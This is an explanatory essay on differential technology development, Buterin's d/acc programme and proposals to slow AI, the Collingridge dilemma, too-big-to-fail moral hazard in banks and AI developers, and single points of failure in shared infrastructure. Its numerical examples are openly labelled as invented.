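A society that wants better medicine soon and a low risk of extinction can speed up some technologies and delay others. For example, it can spend heavily on vaccines and ageing research while delaying the most dangerous experiments in virology. Bostrom proposed this strategy, called differential technology development, in 2002. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he used it to ask whether advanced AI should come before or after other powerful technologies.

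The case for changing the order of technologies starts from Bostrom's technology completion conjecture, that people will eventually obtain every important capability that is possible unless scientific and technological work more or less stops. If so, humanity cannot avoid dangerous technologies forever, but it can affect what else it has when they arrive. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages. If vaccines had come first, they could have prevented the great epidemics that followed Europeans to the Americas.

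Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, turned the idea into advice for governments, companies and charities that fund research. They sort technologies by their effect on a particular risk. Most of the examples here are Sandberg's:

| Kind of technology | Effect on the risk | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-increasing | Creates or worsens it | Making a virus more transmissible |
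| Safety | Changes the dangerous technology so that it does less harm | Code locks on nuclear weapons |
| Defensive | Reduces the harm but leaves the dangerous technology as it is | Seat belts and airbags |
| Substitute | Brings the same benefit with less risk | Solar power in place of coal |

The order of development can matter even within a single machine. The United States began fitting code locks to its nuclear weapons in the 1960s, after the military had built its procedures around weapons without them. Officers resented the locks and may have deliberately set the codes to a row of zeros.

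### Pandemic defences before or after easy pathogen design

Suppose that two advances will arrive twenty years apart. One makes it easy for a small group to design a pandemic virus. The other is a set of defences: early detection, clean indoor air and fast vaccines. Suppose also that, once design is easy, engineered pandemics carry an existential risk of 0.5 percent a year without the defences and 0.05 percent with them. (All these numbers are made up.)

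| | Defences in 2040, easy design in 2060 | Easy design in 2040, defences in 2060 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk per year, 2040 to 2060 | practically 0 | 0.5% |
| Chance of catastrophe by 2060 | practically 0 | 9.5% |
| Risk per year after 2060 | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Both societies have the same technologies by 2060, so neither has progressed faster overall. Their risks differ only because one of them spends twenty years with the dangerous technology but without the defences. If general acceleration let that society make the same progress in ten years, its chance of catastrophe would fall to 4.9 percent. But bringing forward only the defences would reduce the risk just as much, without also hastening the next dangerous invention.

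The defences reduce how many people each infected person infects. Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, imagines a new virus appearing in 2042. Within a day of the virus being sequenced, people can update their pocket air testers to detect it, and a vaccine recipe that any modern medical facility can use is expected within weeks. The outbreak ends in two months because air filtering has already cut transmission and 60 percent of people wear a mask or stay home when they should.

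Some invented figures show why the combination matters. Suppose each infected person normally infects four others, clean air halves that number, and the 60 percent who take precautions infect nobody. If each round of infection takes six days, ten rounds last about two months:

| Defences in place | People infected by each case | New cases in round ten, starting from 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 105 million |
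| Clean air | 2 | 102,000 |
| Precautions by 60% of people | 1.6 | 11,000 |
| Both | 0.8 | 11 |

The two defences stop the outbreak only when used together. Speed also matters for vaccines. Without other defences, new cases grow from about 100,000 in round five to about 100 million a month later, so a vaccine that takes a year to develop arrives too late for most of the outbreak.

Clean air would do little against a disease that spreads by touch or through food, and some measures aimed at the dangerous technology itself are still necessary. By 2023, a person could design a genetic sequence and have a laboratory make and ship it within five days. Sandberg recommends better screening of such orders, which now relies too much on lists of known pathogens. He also recommends vaccines that protect against a whole class of viruses.

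### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, who created the Ethereum blockchain, built a political programme on this idea. In *My techno-optimism* (2023) he calls it d/acc, in which the d can stand for defence, decentralization, democracy or differential. He shares much of e/acc's enthusiasm, and thinks regulators cost lives by approving drugs too slowly, but he wants developers to be far more selective about what they build. He divides defensive technology into four areas:

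| Area | Examples |
|---|---|
| Physical infrastructure | Satellite internet; ways to live without long supply chains |
| Biology | Air filtering, wastewater monitoring, rapid tests, vaccines that people can make locally |
| Computer security | Secure chips in phones; proofs of identity that reveal nothing else about a person |
| Information | Community Notes, which adds corrections to social media posts when users across the political spectrum approve them |

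Defending information is harder than computer security because people disagree about who is misleading whom, whereas everyone can recognise someone emptying a stranger's bank account as an attacker.

Bostrom's principle doesn't specify who should control the defences, whereas Buterin insists that no central authority should. He fears that AI will remove an old limit on tyranny by letting rulers watch everyone. OpenAI served over a hundred million customers with 500 employees, and he thinks similar tools could let a political elite of 500 people control a country. The authority in charge may also be the source of the danger. Buterin points out that governments funded research that may have caused Covid, and that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the disease was airborne.

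Buterin also believes that free societies do best where defence is easy. His favourite example is Switzerland, with its mountains and powerful local governments. Where attack is easy, he expects constant danger until somebody offers protection and takes permanent control. But castles also made defence easy, and they mostly served the lords who owned them. Buterin himself mentions castles as the kind of defence he does not want. Defensive technology therefore supports freedom only if ordinary people can own and run it, which is a reason to favour air filters over missile shields.

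His readers seem to share his distrust of central control. In nine small Twitter polls, he asked whether people would prefer a ten-year delay in advanced AI for everyone or a monopoly by one group with a ten-year head start. The delay won all nine, whether the group was a company, a government or an international body. Twitter users who answer such polls aren't representative of the public, but the results suggest that some people who dislike regulation dislike monopoly more.

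### Who pays for defences

Nobody can charge the public for preventing a pandemic, and inventors may struggle to earn a living from a vaccine design that anyone can copy for free. Much of the early money for Buterin's programme came from a 2021 windfall of Shiba Inu coins, a cryptocurrency, which paid for two organisations. CryptoRelief has been building up medical research in India. Balvi funds riskier projects against airborne disease, including germ-killing ultraviolet light, cheap air testing and the vaccine developers RaDVaC and PopVax. It requires everything it funds to be open source. Entrepreneur First, which helps people found companies, also started a programme called def/acc. The careers charity 80,000 Hours advertised the programme alongside its interview with Buterin.

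In January 2025, Buterin reported progress on open-source vaccines and said several of Balvi's grantees were building successful businesses. These results are encouraging for the projects, but they do not measure how much safer the world is from pandemics.

Buterin has also worked on how to divide the money. Quadratic funding, which favours projects with many supporters, tended to reward visible apps over the obscure software they depend on. His newer scheme, deep funding, asks jurors which of two projects contributed more to a given result, and by how much. AI models then extend these judgments to thousands of other comparisons, and the scheme gives most weight to the models that agree best with the jurors. Buterin prefers narrow questions because people are bad at answering broad ones. In a well-known study, people offered about $80 to save 2,000 birds and about the same to save 200,000.

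### Slowing AI if defences come too late

Buterin thought the most compelling criticism of his first essay came from people worried about AI. They argued that if human-level AI is three years away and superintelligence three years after that, there is no time to build all these defences, so somebody also has to slow the dangerous technology. In 2025 he accepted this argument and made two proposals.

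Buterin's first proposal is legal liability for people who use, supply or develop an AI that causes harm. He would extend it to the owners of any equipment that an AI hacks into and uses to cause a catastrophe, which would give every company with a server a reason to secure it. A court cannot award damages after an existential catastrophe, so liability has to deter people by making them pay for smaller accidents that happen first. Buterin concedes that liability would not restrain armies.

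If liability proved too weak, he would want the ability to cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless they received new signatures every week from three international bodies, at least one of which had no military ties. The signatures would cover every chip or none, so no government could exempt its own army. He prefers to regulate hardware because rules based on the cost of training a model quickly become outdated. A 2024 California bill covered models that cost over $100 million to train, and soon afterwards the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a leading model for about $6 million.

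Buterin describes both proposals as stopgaps, since what needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years. A pause helps only if people use it to build defences, and his claim that a year of emergency effort can achieve as much as a hundred years of complacency is a guess. The chip scheme is also in tension with his dislike of central control. All three bodies have to sign, so any one of them could shut down most of the world's AI, or threaten to. They could not use the chips to spy on anyone or decide what people run on them, so their power would be much narrower than a world monopoly on AI, but it is still a lot to entrust to three institutions.

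### The Collingridge dilemma

Reordering technologies requires knowing which ones are dangerous. In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued that this knowledge usually comes too late, a problem now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, people can easily change it but cannot foresee its effects. By the time they can see the effects, industries and habits depend on the technology and changing it has become expensive.

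Even people with strong reasons to predict a technology's effects correctly have failed to do so. Hiram Maxim, who invented the machine gun, said it would make war impossible. In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev worked out how to keep surfaces from reflecting radar. Military censors saw no use in his work and let him publish it, and American engineers used it to build a stealth bomber.

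Sandberg thinks prediction is often possible anyway. The danger may be part of what defines a technology, as when researchers deliberately make a pathogen spread more easily. Before anybody had built a nuclear bomb, physicists knew it would be far more destructive than ordinary bombs, because nuclear reactions release so much more energy than chemical ones. Prediction is also easier when a technology improves gradually or spreads slowly. It is hardest for general-purpose technologies such as AI.

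Another way to avoid the dilemma is to wait until the harm is visible and then develop a substitute. *Differential technology development* (2022) says in its original abstract that the approach can still help late in the spread of a harmful technology, and gives low-emission energy as its example. The price of solar panels has fallen by about 20 percent each time total shipments have doubled, so ten doublings, or roughly a thousandfold increase in shipments, cut the price to 11 percent of its starting level. This works for a harm like climate change, which builds up over decades, but it would not help against a virus that kills most of its victims in the first year.

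Having many independent funders makes it more likely that someone will fund a valuable protective project, but also that someone will fund a harmful one by mistake. If ten funders each have only a 30 percent chance of recognising a protective project's value, the chance that at least one will fund it is 97 percent. If each has a 5 percent chance of mistaking a harmful project for a protective one, there is a 40 percent chance that at least one will fund that project. Sandberg emphasises the first effect, but the second, called the unilateralist's curse, is a serious problem for anyone who wants to fund defence through many independent donors.

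### Defences that help attackers

Many technologies do not fit neatly into the classification. A missile shield protects a city, but it also lets the government behind it attack others with less fear of retaliation. Researchers have proposed vaccines that spread by themselves among wild animals, which could stop diseases before they reach people, but biosecurity experts worry about viruses engineered to spread. Buterin admits that any classification will be imperfect, but argues that it can still be useful, as ideas like freedom and equality are despite their unclear boundaries. This is a reasonable defence of the general idea, but a funder still has to decide whether to support the self-spreading vaccine.

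Advanced AI is the most important case because it may be both the greatest danger and the best defence against other dangers. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) guessed that a year of safety research would lower the risk from superintelligence by about one percentage point, far more than the natural risk added by a year's delay. But during that delay, other dangerous technologies, such as advanced synthetic biology, could arrive with no superintelligence to help control them. The principle of developing safe technologies first therefore does not settle whether AI should come before or after them.

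Protective knowledge can also speed up dangerous work. If better containment halves the risk of each experiment on deadly viruses, but laboratories respond by running three times as many, the total risk rises by half. Similarly, Binder's imagined government launched its AI as soon as somebody published a good enough safety technique. A method that makes an AI follow instructions more reliably also makes it more profitable, which encourages companies to build more powerful ones.

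The safest investments are therefore defences that are no use to an attacker and can be developed without first creating the danger, such as air filters. Research that makes viruses more dangerous in order to prepare vaccines against them does not qualify, because it creates the danger first.

### Does reordering neglect plain restraint?

Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, ask why researchers who blame most existential risk on new technologies so rarely ask how to stop those technologies. They think the field treats technological advance as almost unstoppable and settles for differential development without showing that it works better than a ban. Differential development seems harder to them, because it requires people to predict the dangers of inventions that do not exist yet, then speed up some and slow down others worldwide, even though the inventions depend on one another.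 They also object that Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe, which includes permanent stagnation, makes restraint look like defeat.

Cremer and Kemp's complaint about the definition is strong, but it does not apply to a temporary ban, or to a permanent ban on a single line of research. Differential development has also always included slowing some technologies. The original 2022 abstract included delaying risk-increasing technologies, and the peer-reviewed version by Sandbrink (2024), in *Risk-sensitive innovation*, uses the words "delay or halt". In practice, though, supporters give more attention to speeding other technologies up. Sandberg openly says he finds this more promising, partly because researchers welcome new funding and fight any threat to the funding they have. Cremer and Kemp could fairly answer that this is how restraint gets neglected.

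The factual disagreement is about whether bans work. Cremer and Kemp cite a 1970s treaty against using the weather as a weapon, which seems to have curtailed research after the United States tried to lengthen the monsoon during the Vietnam War. Sandberg also counts the treaty as a success, but notes that the technology was limited and unreliable, and that useful military weather control still does not exist. Armies therefore gave up little by renouncing it. Sandberg surveys past bans and finds that they tend to work when a technology needs large, visible facilities, when few people want it, or when a single authority can decide, and tend to fail when many people want something they can make cheaply and in private.

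By those standards, a ban is a poor defence against pathogen design once the equipment is cheap, which is when clean air and fast vaccines matter most. The most powerful AI is a mixed case. Training it takes enormous data centres that are hard to hide, but many companies and governments want it.

The objection about foresight also applies to bans, because a government has to recognise a danger before it can prohibit it. A ban arguably requires less foresight than a plan that depends on how several technologies will interact, because it involves a judgment about only one. General defences require even less, since an air filter works against an airborne virus that nobody has thought of yet. A government can also install air filters and still ban the experiments that might create such a virus.

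## How being too big to fail can encourage dangerous risks

A government can ban a dangerous experiment only if it is willing to act against the organisation that runs it. Acting against a small laboratory is easy enough, but it is much harder to act against an organisation that millions of people depend on for their savings, wages or electricity. Managers who know this may take risks they would otherwise avoid. Economists have studied the problem most closely in banking, where governments have repeatedly rescued large firms from the results of their own risk-taking.

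### What makes a bank too big to fail

A firm is too big to fail if its size, complexity, interconnectedness and critical functions mean that its sudden liquidation would severely damage the financial system and the economy. Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve during the 2008 financial crisis, gave this definition in testimony to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2010). The Congressional Research Service (2024), in *“Too Big to Fail” Financial Institutions*, considers "too interconnected to fail" more apt, because the main danger is that one firm's collapse will bring down the firms that deal with it.

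Governments rescue such firms by arranging mergers, lending them money or investing in them. Bernanke said they do this to protect the economy, not as a favour to the owners, and that in the middle of a crisis a rescue is usually the best of bad alternatives. The investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt in September 2008 without a rescue, and its failure made the financial crisis much worse.

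Investors can expect a rescue even if the government has promised never to bail anyone out, because when a giant firm is about to collapse, keeping the promise does more harm than breaking it. Bernanke thought such promises would not be credible on their own, because even if one administration let a large firm fail, investors would expect a later one to give in. The US government does not officially recognise any firm as too big to fail, since it does not want to imply that it would help.

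### Why protected firms take bad gambles

Moral hazard is the tendency to take more risk when someone else will bear the loss. Suppose a project has a 90 percent chance of gaining 10 and a 10 percent chance of losing 100. The expected gain is 9 and the expected loss is 10, so society would lose 1 on average and should refuse the project. A firm that can lose at most 5 expects to gain 8.5 (9 − 0.5), so it goes ahead. The firm would accept any chance of failure below about 67 percent, whereas society should refuse anything above about 9 percent.

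Every limited company has a cap of this kind, because shareholders can lose only what they have invested. Lenders normally restrain the risk-taking this encourages. Suppose the firm puts up 5 of its own money and borrows 95. Lenders who expect to lose the 95 one time in ten will want about 10.6 in extra interest whenever the project succeeds. The project earns less than that, so the firm drops it. Lenders who expect a rescue ask for nothing extra, and the firm keeps its expected gain of 8.5. Taxpayers then bear an average cost of 9.5, leaving society with an expected loss of 1.

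Bernanke described the same mechanism, in which creditors who expect a rescue demand less compensation for risk and monitor the firm less closely. His prominent examples were Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two private mortgage companies that investors believed the government would back. Hedge funds, which many people had feared before the crisis, generally contributed little to it. He suggested that this may have been partly because the fear made their creditors more careful.

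Guarantees can also make banks more careful. A protected bank borrows cheaply, so it can expect larger future profits, and managers who would lose those profits in a failure have a reason to avoid one. The firm in the example would refuse the project if failure also cost it future profits worth more than 85. The effect therefore depends largely on the terms of the rescue. If the owners and managers stay in place, they have little reason to be careful, but if the government protects customers and wipes out the owners, most of that reason remains.

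### German banks that lost their guarantee

Economists cannot tell from theory which effect is larger, but a change in German law allowed them to test it. German savings banks belong to local governments, and until 2001 public guarantees kept them from technically becoming insolvent. Commercial banks complained that this was unfair competition. After a lawsuit, the European Union ordered Germany to end the guarantees, and Germany phased them out for new debts between 2001 and 2005. No financial crisis prompted the change, so any shift in the banks' lending is easier to attribute to the loss of the guarantees.

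*The Impact of Public Guarantees on Bank Risk Taking* (Gropp, Gruendl and Guettler, 2012) examined the accounts of about 88,000 businesses that borrowed from 452 German savings banks between 1996 and 2006. After the decision to end the banks' state guarantee, they cut off their riskiest borrowers. The average borrower's score on a standard measure of financial health rose by 7.7 percent, and the average loan shrank by 17.5 percent. The remaining borrowers paid 0.88 percentage points more in interest, although they were safer. Banks that had gained most from the guarantee changed the most, and a control group of other German banks showed none of these effects. Investors also began to demand higher returns on the savings banks' bonds right after the announcement, which is consistent with their having relied on the state's backing.

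The direction of these results is more certain than their size. An earlier version, also titled *The impact of public guarantees on bank risk taking*, estimated the rise in interest rates at 0.46 points, about half the later estimate. The savings banks were small, with average assets of €1.8 billion. Their size made the experiment cleaner, since a giant bank might have kept an unspoken guarantee after losing the official one. But it also makes the study only indirect evidence about a giant firm whose investors merely hope for a rescue, though it is strong evidence about official guarantees for small, conventional lenders.

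### Fewer crises where banks are larger

The economists Thorsten Beck, Asli Demirgüç-Kunt and Ross Levine studied data from 70 countries between 1980 and 1997. They found fewer banking crises in countries with more concentrated banking systems, measured by the share of bank assets that the three largest banks held. This is the opposite of what we might expect if large protected banks take more risk.

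According to NBER's *Bank Concentration and Crises* (2004), a summary of the research, they counted a crisis as systemic if it met any of three conditions:

- the government took emergency measures, such as freezing deposits or nationalising banks on a large scale
- bad loans and other non-performing assets reached 10 percent of the total
- the rescue cost at least 2 percent of GDP

*Bank Concentration and Fragility* (Beck, Demirguc-Kunt and Levine, 2005) found that countries with more concentrated banking had fewer banking crises, even after allowing for differences in regulation, institutions and economic conditions. A lack of competition does not seem to explain this, because countries that made it easy to open new banks also had fewer crises. The paper suggests that larger banks may be better diversified. A bank that lends across a whole country can survive a bad year in one region.

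This is evidence against assuming that small institutions are safer, and the 2008 crisis provided more. Many banks had set up separate funds to hold mortgages and other loans. Most of these funds were so small that a regulator trying to close one would have struggled to show that it threatened even the bank behind it. But together, as Bernanke testified, the funds made the whole system vulnerable.

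The cross-country study, however, counts crises and does little to measure the damage each one did. In a hypothetical case, a country with many small banks has a crisis every 20 years that costs 5 percent of a year's GDP, while a country with three giant banks has one every 40 years that costs 20 percent. The second country has half as many crises but twice the average annual cost. The data also end a decade before 2008, when the failure or near-failure of several very large firms worsened the financial crisis. If a failure could be permanent, its severity matters far more than the number of smaller failures a country avoids.

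### Capital surcharges and the empty bucket

After 2008, regulators tried to make large banks safer without breaking them up. One of their main tools is a capital surcharge, which requires a bank to fund more of its business with shareholders' money and less with debt. The international rules come from the Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors that scores banks on how large, interconnected, complex and global they are and how hard they would be to replace (*Global systemically important banks*, 2021). A bank that made up the whole sample would score 10,000, so a score of 430 is roughly 4.3 percent of the total.

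The rates in the table come from the Basel Committee's *Systemically important bank buffers* (2019). The numbers of banks come from Yicai Global's *FSB Keeps China’s Five Large State-Owned Banks in Same Buckets* (2026), a report on the latest official list. The surcharge is a percentage of the bank's risk-weighted assets, which are its loans and investments, with riskier ones counted more heavily.

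| Bucket | Score | Surcharge | Banks, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 130–229 | 1.0% | 16 |
| 2 | 230–329 | 1.5% | 7 |
| 3 | 330–429 | 2.0% | 5 |
| 4 | 430–529 | 2.5% | 1 (JPMorgan Chase) |
| 5 | 530–629 | 3.5% | none |

The committee left the top bucket empty to discourage the largest banks from becoming more important to the system. A bank with $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets would need another $10 billion of shareholders' money to move from bucket 4 to bucket 5, twice as much as for any earlier step. If a bank enters bucket 5, the committee will create a sixth at 4.5 percent, so that there is always an empty bucket with a higher surcharge above the largest bank. National rules can be stricter. Migliorato (2025), in *JP Morgan attracts bigger add-on from Fed’s G-Sib scoring*, reported that the Federal Reserve's method gives JPMorgan double the international surcharge.

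The gamble from earlier gives a sense of what surcharges can and cannot do. Each unit of loss that moves from taxpayers to the firm's owners or creditors lowers the firm's expected gain by 0.1:

| Owners lose | Creditors lose | Taxpayers lose | Firm's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 95 | 8.5 |
| 8.5 | 0 | 91.5 | 8.15 |
| 8.5 | 20 | 71.5 | 6.15 |
| 5 | 95 | 0 | −1 |

Adding 3.5 to the owners' stake, as in the second row, barely changes the decision. A surcharge helps a bank survive moderate losses but does little to deter it from a gamble whose worst outcome is many times its capital. Making creditors pay has more effect, so many countries have also created resolution regimes, legal procedures that let the authorities take over a failing bank, keep its essential services running and impose losses on its shareholders and creditors.

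The Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that monitors the financial system, evaluated the reforms. FSB (2020) reported that the most important banks had doubled their capital ratios since 2011. FSB (2021) concluded that the reforms had reduced moral hazard and systemic risk without serious side effects, although gaps remained. Few banks had gone through resolution by then, so the evaluators relied on indirect evidence, such as whether investors seemed to expect losses if a bank failed. CORE Econ's *Too big to fail* defends this approach on the grounds that borrowing costs and lending decisions respond to reforms before any bank fails. This argument is reasonable, but many of the evaluators came from the central banks responsible for the reforms. The Covid-19 pandemic was also a poor test of the reforms because governments were supporting the whole economy.

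In March 2023, the Swiss bank Credit Suisse, then on the list of systemically important banks, was close to collapse. The authorities had prepared a resolution plan but instead arranged a sale to its rival UBS, backed by state guarantees, which left Switzerland with one giant bank instead of two.

Banks have also temporarily lowered their scores for systemic importance to avoid a higher surcharge. In 2024 the Basel Committee proposed measures against this "window-dressing". BusinessLIVE (2024) reported that regulators called the practice unacceptable.

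### From bad loans to catastrophes

A government can cover a bank's losses afterwards, but no government could compensate for the damage from an engineered pandemic or a permanent loss of control over AI. Suppose a company worth $500 billion has a new technology with a 1 percent chance of doing $100 trillion of damage, a little less than the world produces in a year. The expected harm is $1 trillion, but the owners can lose only the value of the company, so their expected loss is $5 billion. They profit on average from going ahead if they expect to earn more than that.

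A company building a dangerous technology can ignore most of the harm it might cause, even if nobody has promised to rescue it. Its creditors won't restrain it either, because they risk only the money they lent. Hope of a bailout makes the problem worse by letting the company borrow more cheaply, so it can build the technology sooner and on a larger scale.

Moral hazard is likely to be weaker for extinction than for smaller disasters, because an AI that killed everyone would also kill the people who decided to build it. By contrast, a banker can keep last year's bonus after a crash, and a company's leaders could be unharmed by a pandemic it caused that killed millions. Some moral hazard remains even for extinction, because the leaders' own lives are only a few of the eight billion at stake, and they may gain far more wealth or fame than other people if the technology works.

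Large companies pose a further problem because regulators may not dare to shut them down. Suppose a regulator discovers a flaw that might cause damage of 1,000. If closing the company would cost the economy 2, the regulator should act whenever the chance of disaster is above 0.2 percent, but if closing it would cost 50, the threshold rises to 5 percent. Even an honest and competent regulator will tolerate 25 times as much risk from a company the economy depends on, and the company can raise the limit further by making itself harder to replace.

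Critics of the banks coined "too big to jail" for this kind of immunity, one of several variations on "too big to fail" that American Action Forum lists. The record before 2008 suggests that regulators can hesitate well before they have to consider closing a firm. Bernanke acknowledged that regulators had sometimes known about weaknesses in large banks' risk management but had not pushed hard enough to get them fixed. The regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac also had to promote home ownership, which made it harder to restrain their lending.

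Finally, a powerful company can help write its own rules. The Levy Institute's *Too Big to Fail* describes how officials promise "never again" while bailing out banks, then approve mergers between large banks once times are good. A few firms gain a lot from lenient rules and will pay to lobby for them, while the costs are spread across everyone else, often years later. Competition can limit this influence. In the German case, commercial banks had the money and the motive to challenge the savings banks' guarantees, and they won. Nobody would have the same motive if a company had no rivals, or if every large company in the industry had the same protection.

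Breaking up large companies would not solve the whole problem. A start-up worth $10 million has even less to lose than a company worth $500 billion, and may have fewer future profits to protect. Size adds the hope of a rescue, regulators' reluctance to act, and political influence. In an extreme case, size might also help a company seize power, which is a different danger from moral hazard.

### OpenAI and the federal backstop

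AI companies have already faced the question of bailouts. In November 2025 Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, raised the idea of a federal "backstop" in an interview with *The Wall Street Journal*, hinting that the government might step in if the company's finances faltered. OpenAI was then worth about $500 billion. David Sacks, who led AI policy at the White House, said there would be no bailout, and Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, backed away from the idea.

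In *How To Grow Too Big To Fail*, Leicht doubts that OpenAI was mainly seeking a bailout. He thinks the company benefits from seeming too big to fail, because that reassures investors and gives politicians a reason to keep supporting the industry. He attributes this impression to the company's part in a rising stock market, its deals with other firms and foreign governments, and the growing strategic value of AI.

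Lenders set their terms before anyone knows whether a rescue will come, so the impression that one will come matters as much for moral hazard as the rescue itself. If the lenders in the earlier example think there is an even chance of a bailout, the firm still expects to gain 3.75 from its harmful project. If they think the chance is about 10 percent, the firm breaks even. That threshold is low because the project is only slightly bad for society, and a worse project would need a stronger expectation of rescue. Even so, a denial like Sacks's has to be very convincing to remove the incentive completely.

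Leicht gives three reasons to believe the denial. First, governments rescue firms for their political importance, not their stock market value. OpenAI employs few people, mostly in California, whereas the American carmakers that the government rescued in 2008 and 2009 had many workers in Michigan, an important state in elections. The government rescued Lockheed in 1971 because the armed forces needed it, but the strategic case for saving OpenAI would be weaker after a crash, because the crash would suggest that AI was less valuable than its promoters claimed. Second, other companies could take over the data centres, the chips and most of the staff. Third, AI is unpopular, so a bailout would be too.

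These are good reasons to doubt that a bailout was likely at the time, but they could weaken as more of the economy comes to rely on AI. Leicht finds it hard to see how OpenAI could fail and the rest of the industry survive. If he is right, a government that cared only about American AI in general might still have to save OpenAI. Leicht opposes making the public bear the risks of one company's strategy but wants governments to reduce the financial risk of building AI infrastructure as a whole. Broad support avoids favouritism, but it can still cause moral hazard if every developer expects the public to share its losses.

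### Where the comparison with banks fails

Unlike a bank, which does most of its damage by failing, an AI developer could do most of its damage while prospering, by building or releasing a dangerous system. More capital would keep the developer solvent without making its AI any safer, and might help it build more powerful systems. But a developer short of money could also be dangerous, for example if it cut back on testing, so a financial cushion might raise or lower the risk.

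An AI developer's collapse would probably do less damage than a bank's. Panic can ruin a bank within days and spread to other banks, while a bankrupt developer's data centres can keep running under new owners. Regulators can base bank surcharges on the cost of past crises, but they have no comparable record of AI catastrophes.

The separation between those who take risks and those who bear them carries over from banking to AI. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks over several rounds, in which they could see one another's reasons and change their answers. The experts judged that users and the general public were the most vulnerable, but that AI developers and governments had the most responsibility for preventing harm. Saeri and colleagues call this mismatch a form of moral hazard. That goes a little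 too far, since patients are also more exposed than surgeons, and this does not make surgeons reckless. Moral hazard requires that developers take more risk because others will bear the loss, and a survey about vulnerability cannot show that they do.

### Duties that grow with a developer's importance

An AI version of the bank surcharge would increase a developer's safety duties instead of its required capital. These duties might include outside testing, insurance and rehearsed plans for shutting a system down. A regulator could base the score on what the developer's strongest models can do, how many hospitals, banks and government offices rely on them, and how long those customers would need to switch to another supplier. It could also copy the empty bucket by publishing stricter duties for a level that no developer has reached, so that companies would know in advance what duties they would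 take on by growing.

Duties that make a shutdown less harmful may be the most valuable. If customers could move to another supplier quickly enough to cut the losses from closure from 50 to 5, the regulator in the earlier example would act at a 0.5 percent chance of disaster instead of waiting for 5 percent. Such duties are the closest equivalent to a bank resolution regime, which keeps payments running while the authorities deal with a failing bank.

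Developers could try to game the score, as banks have. A measure based on customers would miss a powerful model that a company used only for its own research, so regulators would also need access to internal systems. An official list of indispensable developers might encourage moral hazard, because investors could read it as a promise of rescue. The US government has the same worry about calling any firm too big to fail, although it identifies some firms as posing systemic risks.

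A score that mainly measured dependence would also give a low rating to a small developer with a very dangerous model. Shutting that developer down would cost the economy almost nothing, but a regulator would have to know about the model in time. Requirements to test for dangerous capabilities therefore need to apply to developers of every size, with further duties for those that would be hard to shut down.

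## How shared infrastructure can turn one failure into many

A large company can do widespread damage even if it never takes risks hoping to be rescued. When thousands of organisations depend on its software or data centres, an ordinary mistake can stop them all at once. Engineers call a component whose breakdown stops everything that depends on it a single point of failure.

### One supplier or ten

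Suppose ten hospitals each run their own computer system, and each system has a 1 percent chance of failing on a given day. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail on the same day is 0.01 to the tenth power, or 10^−20. If all ten hospitals instead rely on a single supplier with the same 1 percent chance of failing, the chance of losing all ten is 1 percent.

The expected number of system failures is 0.1 a day whether the systems are separate or share a supplier. Sharing a supplier makes outages rarer, but each one takes down every system. Small outages are fairly common when the systems are separate, and large ones practically never happen.

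| | Ten separate systems | One shared supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Expected failures per day | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance that at least one hospital fails | 9.6% | 1% |
| Chance that four or more fail | 0.0002% | 1% |
| Chance that all ten fail | 10^−20 | 1% |
| Average daily cost if every failure costs $1 million | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Average daily cost if harm grows with the square of the number of failures | $109,000 | $1 million |

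If every failure costs $1 million regardless of the others, the two arrangements cost the same on average. But harm often grows faster than the number of failures. When one hospital's system is down, ambulances can go to the other nine, but when all ten are down they have nowhere to go. In the last row, where one failure costs $1 million, two cost $4 million and ten cost $100 million, sharing a supplier makes the average cost about nine times as high.

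Separate systems may still depend on the same power supply. If there is a 0.1 percent chance each day of a power cut that stops all ten hospitals, the daily chance of losing all ten is at least 0.1 percent, however many separate computer systems they buy.

### The fragile world hypothesis

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis mostly concerns inventions that are dangerous in themselves. In *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, Manheim argues that useful and mostly harmless inventions could also bring down civilisation, because people come to depend on more and more of them. He hypothesises that if technological development continues indefinitely, the systems people depend on will become so fragile that a shock large enough to cause complete collapse is almost certain.

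He begins with a system that needs every one of its N components. If the components fail independently, with probabilities F₁, F₂ and so on, the chance that the system fails is

1 − (1 − F₁) × (1 − F₂) × … × (1 − F_N)

A traditional family farm needed the family, a blacksmith and draft animals, and it could often borrow from a neighbour. A modern farm may need satellite positioning, specialised chips, an internet connection and remote servers. Even if each component is as reliable as before, a system with more of them fails more often:

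| Essential components, each with a 1% chance of failure | Chance of system failure, no backups | With an independent backup for each |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3% | 0.03% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 63% | 1% |
| 300 | 95% | 3% |

Backups solve most of the problem in this example, so the hypothesis depends on companies having too few of them. Manheim expects companies to cut spare capacity because it costs money and they rarely use it. They also bear only part of the harm from a failure, so they will spend less on reliability than would be best for society. The backups they do buy are often copies of the original, and copies of a program contain the same bugs, whereas in an ecosystem several different species may do the same job.

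Shared components can also be hard to see. Carmakers with several suppliers of metallic paint discovered in 2011 that all those suppliers bought pigment from one factory, which a tsunami in Japan had shut down. Manheim cites research on consumer goods, health care and manufacturing firms in which 12 to 13 percent of a firm's direct suppliers depended on the same suppliers further up the chain.

He thinks moderate spending on reliability may even add to the danger. If failures are rare, companies have time to build more systems on top of a flawed one and scrap the older equipment. The workers who knew how to use that equipment also leave. When the failure comes, it affects more people, and returning to the older equipment is harder.

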